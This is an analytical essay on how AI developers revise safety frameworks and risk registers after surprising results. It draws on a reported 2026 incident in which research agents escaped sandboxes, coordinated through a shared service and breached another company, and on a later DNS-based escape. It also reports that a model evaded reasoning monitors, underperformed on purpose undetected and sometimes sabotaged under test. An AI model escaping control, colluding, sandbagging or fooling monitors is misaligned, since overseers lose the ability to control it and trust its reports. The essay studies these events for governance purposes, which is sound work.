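Some surprising results do not require a new policy. A framework contains rules for all of a developer's models, while a model report or system card describes the evidence about one of them. Staff can decide where a change belongs by asking whether it would still be needed if the developer withdrew the model. The rule that monitors must stay on during every test would still be needed, so it belongs in the framework. Astra's rate of 29.2 per cent applies only to Astra, so it belongs in the report.

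Anthropic makes a similar separation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, contains the general commitments. In periodic Risk Reports, the company describes what its models can do, how they could cause harm and which safeguards are in place, and then judges the overall risk. One report can cover several models, so it can include a danger that depends on more than one of them. Anthropic can change an estimate in the next report without revising the policy.

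This arrangement makes quick updates easier, but it also makes safeguards easier to drop. A policy contains promises, while a report mostly describes what a company has done, so a developer that moves a safeguard from the policy to the report can later drop it without formally breaking a promise. Developers should put new evidence in the report and any duty that follows from it in the policy.

The EU code (Samwald et al.) also requires a report on each model. The developer has to explain why the risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Staff can use those conditions as triggers for amendments. For Astra, one might be "the model completes an attack outside its scope despite narrow instructions". If a trigger occurs, the developer must update the report within a reasonable time and send it to the AI Office within five business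 days of approval.

For their most capable models, signatories must also send an updated report at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI's version of the exception is looser because it mentions only capabilities that "have not materially changed". A model that has become more inclined to attack outside systems, but no better at it, would need a scheduled update under the code but might not under OpenAI's wording. OpenAI separately promises an update if something undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, which should cover a serious case. Copying the code's wording would be simpler.

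Developers can also correct a model report without changing any rules. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes to Astra's system card. On 22 September it corrected the results of a health test that it had run with the wrong configuration, and noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations. Readers can therefore tell that the test was at fault and the model had not changed.

### Signs that a revision has weakened a commitment

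Developers can also use an amendment to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that some of the twelve frameworks they studied appeared to have become weaker or less specific over time without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment when a developer publishes neither a change log nor its reasons, though they do not claim that every such change was wrong.

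The frameworks were already weak compared with practices in other high-risk industries. Anthropic's had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A developer that combined the best practices from all the frameworks would have scored 54 per cent.

The law may encourage vague writing. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to prove that a developer broke a precise promise, so lawyers have a reason to prefer phrases like "as appropriate". At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Safety staff should therefore have to agree in writing to any change that makes a commitment less specific.

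An outsider can look for these changes by saving each version of a framework and comparing the texts. Stelling and colleagues criticise several of these kinds of wording, but the examples are invented.

| Sign | Example | Explanation that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A duty becomes optional | "Will pause" becomes "may consider pausing" | The old rule also applied to harmless faults, and a narrower duty replaces it |
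| A number becomes an adjective | "Below 1 per cent a year" becomes "acceptable" | The number came from a faulty test, and the developer gives a date for a new one |
| A fixed standard becomes a comparison | "Blocks 99 per cent of attacks" becomes "matches other developers" | The comparison is an addition, and the fixed minimum remains elsewhere |
| A safeguard becomes a plan | "Monitors every agent" becomes "is developing monitors" | The old monitor failed, and another measure is in place meanwhile |
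| A scenario disappears | The new version has no section on manipulation | A named policy now covers it, with its own tests |
| A threshold moves as a model approaches it | The limit rises in the week before a release | Dated records show that staff chose the new limit before they saw the model's score |

Any one of these changes may have a good explanation, but several in the same revision, all making it easier to release a model, are strong evidence that the company is weakening its standards. Comparisons with competitors deserve particular suspicion, because if every company promises only to match the others, one company's weaker standard can lower everyone's.

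Additions can distract readers from what a developer has removed. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework introduced Research Categories but dropped the dedicated search for unknown risks. Someone who read only the new document would not know that the search had existed. A change log should therefore list deletions first, each with the old wording, the reason for removing it and the evidence that would justify restoring it.

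## Where the difference between updating and adding breaks down in practice

The advice so far has been for staff to update a scenario's probability if it was already on the list and to add the scenario if it wasn't. Much of what OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done since 2025 fits neither description.

### A listed danger that nobody acted on

The escape itself in the Hugging Face breach was not new to OpenAI's list of risks. In 2025 OpenAI had listed the danger of models that bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services". *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an OpenAI policy paper from October 2026, describes the breach in nearly the same terms, saying the models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them".

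But the entry had no effect where the escape happened. OpenAI explained in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest: the internal use of its most capable models and its main reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. It had not monitored some runs in which models used tools, including the July evaluations. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the monitors were off because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

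Underestimating a model is a mistake about probability, so a higher estimate might have led OpenAI to switch on the monitors it already had. OpenAI tested the protections its public products had in July and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. The company ran this test itself, after the event, but the result suggests that the main gap was in where the safeguards applied.

Generally, changing a scenario's probability or adding a new scenario doesn't fix a safeguard that is missing in some settings, so a risk register should also record where each safeguard is running. For sandbox escape, OpenAI's register would have shown "yes" for public products and "no" for the hacking tests. Staff would have struggled to defend that "no", because those tests give a model a reason to hack and remove some of its restraints.

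Other parts of the breach had no clear entry, including the cooperation between agents and the damage to another company. Staff should classify each part of an incident separately, because if they argue about whether the whole incident was "on the list", both sides will have evidence.

### What "Critical" means

OpenAI rates a model as High if it makes existing dangers worse, for example by making ordinary cyberattacks much more frequent. A model is rated Critical if it creates a significant danger of a "qualitatively new threat vector", meaning a route to severe harm with no close precedent.

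Evidence that a model has crossed the Critical threshold is an update, because the threshold is on the list. But the dangers beyond it are new by definition, so crossing it also adds scenarios that nobody has fully described. In biology, for instance, one Critical condition is that the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and staff can't write out every step of an attack that uses something nobody has made.

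The Critical entry for cybersecurity names some specific threats, such as attacks on military systems, industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also includes a warning that new kinds of cyber operation are generally the most serious because they are unpredictable. This warning serves as a catch-all category with a test attached. Someone who thinks all awareness growth is refinement would say that Astra, the first model to reach the Critical level, only gave OpenAI reason to divide the entry more finely. Even on that view, staff would still have to write the finer entries.

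OpenAI had also not specified safeguards for the Critical level. In all three Tracked Categories, its framework required it to halt further development at that level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It apparently had not done so when it placed Astra at Critical on 1 September, and it described the new safeguards in blog posts instead.

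Whether OpenAI followed its own framework depends on how one reads the instruction to "halt". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. By 18 August, OpenAI was running some Astra training and evaluations under its strictest controls, while a significant number of other jobs remained on hold.

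OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, or that the halt ended wherever the new controls were in place. The problem is that the company had to interpret the rule and write the missing standard when it already had the model.

A developer should draft the safeguards for its highest level as soon as a model reaches the level below. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, so starting then would have given it about six months before the August finding on Astra.

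### Broad headings and missing probabilities

How often results seem new also depends on how broad the entries are. A list with only two headings, malicious use and loss of control, will almost never need an addition, because nearly everything fits under one of them.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That category may be enough for a lawsuit, but an engineer needs to know how many of the 80 incidents began with a network fault and how many began with a model that interpreted vague instructions too broadly, because fixing the network would not prevent the second kind.

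Broad rating levels can also hide a surprising result. On 5 November OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Astra had received the same rating two months earlier, when the published examples from expert tests were one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have spent more effort on the later search. But because Critical is the top level, even a very large further advance would not change the rating.

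A practical rule is to split an entry when two versions of the scenario need different safeguards or different tests. For example, one agent leaving its sandbox and a hundred agents leaving together need different tests, so they should have separate entries. Two attacks that the same filter would stop can share an entry.

Published frameworks also give outsiders few probabilities to update. OpenAI's thresholds refer to meaningful increases in risk but don't specify how large an increase is meaningful. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* promises probability estimates but doesn't publish them. Flynn and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's main thresholds as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". The company's lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks differs from the main one only in referring to "significant" rather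 than "severe" harm, and frontierrisk complains that the framework doesn't explain how the two differ in practice.

Outsiders can therefore see when a model crosses a threshold, but not how its probability of crossing changed beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company acts once staff think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that a model has reached Critical. A test that raises the chance from 1 to 9 per cent produces no visible response. A second test raises it from 9 to 11 per cent, and the company pauses its work and makes an announcement. The public hears only about the second test, although the first was much more informative because it made the chance nine times as high.

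OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. This suggests that it acts well before it is sure, but that wording could describe a 5 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance. OpenAI may record a probability in a private register, or staff may go straight from test scores to a judgement without writing one down. In the second case there is no probability to update, and nobody can later check how accurate the judgement was. A developer that doesn't want to publish exact figures could publish ranges, such as "between 5 and 20 per cent".

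### Changes that no surprise prompted

Developers also rearrange their lists for reasons unrelated to any surprising result. In 2025 OpenAI split the Model Autonomy category from its 2023 framework into AI Self-improvement, Long-range Autonomy, and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. It explained that self-improvement posed the distinct risk of a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities and needed its own tests.

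This split changed OpenAI's duties, even though splitting a category should leave the total risk unchanged. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category with thresholds, while the other two, including Long-range Autonomy, became Research Categories without them. OpenAI lists the danger that a model gets past sandboxing under cybersecurity and describes it as arising "in conjunction with" Long-range Autonomy. After the split, only the hacking half of that danger had a threshold. The July breach involved both halves, since the agents could hack and worked for days without anyone directing them.

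OpenAI linked the halves by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards once a model reaches High. A later revision could easily drop that link, so staff who split a category should list every danger that involves more than one of the new parts and give each danger a single owner.

Google DeepMind has moved in the other direction. It once had a separate, exploratory approach to misalignment, with warning levels for when a model starts to reason deceptively. In September 2025 it added procedures for the misalignment risks of models that can greatly speed up AI research. In April 2026 it merged misalignment and AI research into one risk area. frontierrisk presumes it did so because the two have similar paths to harm and need similar safeguards.

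Merging two entries can make later updates harder to interpret. Suppose staff put the yearly risk from misalignment at 0.4 per cent and from runaway AI research at 0.2 per cent, then merge the entries and put the combined risk at 0.5 per cent because the two overlap. If the combined figure later rises to 0.9 per cent, a reader can't tell which danger has grown. Staff should keep the two original estimates under the new heading and continue to update them.

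The same revision introduced Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels, which are set below its main thresholds. One covers stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to hide what it is doing and to understand its own circumstances. A model reaches this level when the company can't rule out that those abilities significantly undermine human control. frontierrisk says this may be the most important of the new levels, but calls it notably vague because outsiders can't tell which tests would determine whether a model has reached it.

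Flynn and colleagues present the new levels as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. They also say the framework changes in response to research, outside advice and lessons from using it. Those lessons may include surprises, but the company describes none.

Laws also lead developers to change their lists. OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, then a year later listed harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it ties to legal thresholds for computing power. OpenAI announced no new evidence about the risk.

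Additions to a framework can come from a new law or a reorganisation as well as from new evidence, so someone who counts them will overestimate how often its developer discovers new dangers. The change log should record which of these prompted each change. For a reorganisation, it should also show where every old entry and duty has gone.

### Safeguards first, list later

OpenAI began changing its safeguards immediately after it linked its agents to the breach, but more than four months later it does not appear to have changed its main public list.

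| 2026 | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| July | Paused models in its research clusters if their runs could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each job before letting it resume |
| August | Isolated model-written code more strictly; removed shared services that might be vulnerable; required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol |
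| September | Tested new models on the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether they would attack surrounding systems; stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days; published early guidelines for safety cases |
| October | Revised the Model Spec, its description of how models should behave |
| November | Introduced a central system for stopping research jobs; described the safety reviews a model must pass before wider use; named four outside assessors |

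The new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.

The central stopping system is called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that every research job has its own identifier and the software running the model requests permission from Control Room before producing each response. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room denies the request. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to work because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again. Any job in which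 a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety justification.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and says it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape their boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. It is therefore testing for a form of the cooperation that made the July breach possible, although the 2025 framework mentions collusion only with models that oversee others. Staff have added the scenario to their tests before adding it to the published list.

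OpenAI is also looking for dangers it hasn't listed. ITPro reported that the company hoped the outside assessors would "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

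OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework* a "living document" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the second version. On 18 August 2026, the company promised to revise the framework to cover safeguards during both training and deployment. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, ideally with a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

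OpenAI does not seem to have released a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* by the start of December 2026. The latest entries on *Safety*, its page of safety announcements, did not include one on 10 November, and the rating of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November used the existing levels. The capability thresholds that OpenAI proposed on 30 November are meant as shared industry standards, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, and do not replace the company's own framework.

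Changing the safeguards first was sensible, because staff can cut a network connection in an afternoon, while revising the list well takes evidence and argument. After several months, though, the delay causes problems. OpenAI has described its new safeguards in separate posts, so readers have to piece together which ones still apply. The rule against live internet access, for example, rests on OpenAI's view of "the current state" of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, but the company doesn't say what improvement would be enough for it to lift the rule.

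When a developer adds a safeguard in an emergency, it should set a deadline, perhaps 60 days, for staff to either write the safeguard into the framework or record why it was only temporary. A longer rewrite of the framework can continue separately.

### The case for keeping the distinction

Despite these problems, the distinction is useful because a developer can decide in advance how to respond to a scenario it has listed, including who will act, what they will stop and what evidence would let them restart it. If nobody has described the danger, staff have to make those decisions as it unfolds.

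OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, a kind of hacking exercise, had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The company responded by planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. The rise might otherwise have started a debate about what it meant, but because the level was already on the list, OpenAI could begin preparing the safeguards before any model reached it.

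The incident of 20 September is more direct evidence. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes how a research model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to gain limited internet access. By then OpenAI knew a model might escape in this general way, had monitors running, and had told staff when to stop a run. The Insider reports that a monitor detected the model contacting an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. Before the July breach, by contrast, about seven weeks passed between the first sighting of a message board and the day OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion.

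The two cases also differ in scale, since the September incident involved one model and did much less damage. Most of what outsiders know about both cases comes from OpenAI. The monitors might have caught the model even if nobody had thought of this kind of escape.

General safeguards give a developer some response to dangers it hasn't listed. For example, Control Room can stop a job whatever the model is doing. But a general response can be too narrow or address the wrong problem. In early July, OpenAI's security staff rebuilt an internal service without finding out that agents were using it as a message board. If the register had included agents that communicate through shared services, the planned response could have been to search the service for messages and stop every agent that had used it.

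A listed scenario can also lack a usable response, as the Critical level did. Staff should therefore ask whether, on the day of the result, the person on duty could have looked up what to do, which is more useful to know than whether the list had a heading for the scenario.

| Event | Could staff have looked up a response? | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave their sandboxes, July | Yes, but OpenAI had not applied it to these tests | Extend the safeguard and raise the probability |
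| Agents cooperate through a shared service, July | No | Write an entry with its own test and response |
| Astra may be Critical, August | Only in part: halt until the safeguards exist | Write the missing safeguards |
| A model gets online through DNS, September | Yes | Follow the response and raise the estimated failure rate of network controls |

Staff can't prepare equally well for everything, so they need to choose which responses to write first. As a rough guide, they can multiply the yearly chance of needing a response by the number of days that preparing it would save. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minor network escape has a 20 per cent chance of happening each year and a prepared response would save 3 days. Preparation then saves an average of 0.6 days a year. If a model has a 2 per cent yearly chance of reaching an unfamiliar top level and preparation would save 40 days,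 the average is 0.8 days a year. The rarer event deserves slightly more attention, even before staff consider how much worse each day without a response could be.

Prepared responses also go out of date. Many of OpenAI's begin when a monitor detects something suspicious in a model's written reasoning. But OpenAI found that Astra could control that reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes got away with sabotage. These results show what Astra can do under pressure rather than what it usually does, since it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's ordinary tests.

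A developer should therefore rehearse its responses with each new model, including runs in which testers tell the model to avoid detection. It should also prepare some responses that don't depend on catching the model, such as OpenAI's cautious upper bound for models that may be underperforming on purpose.
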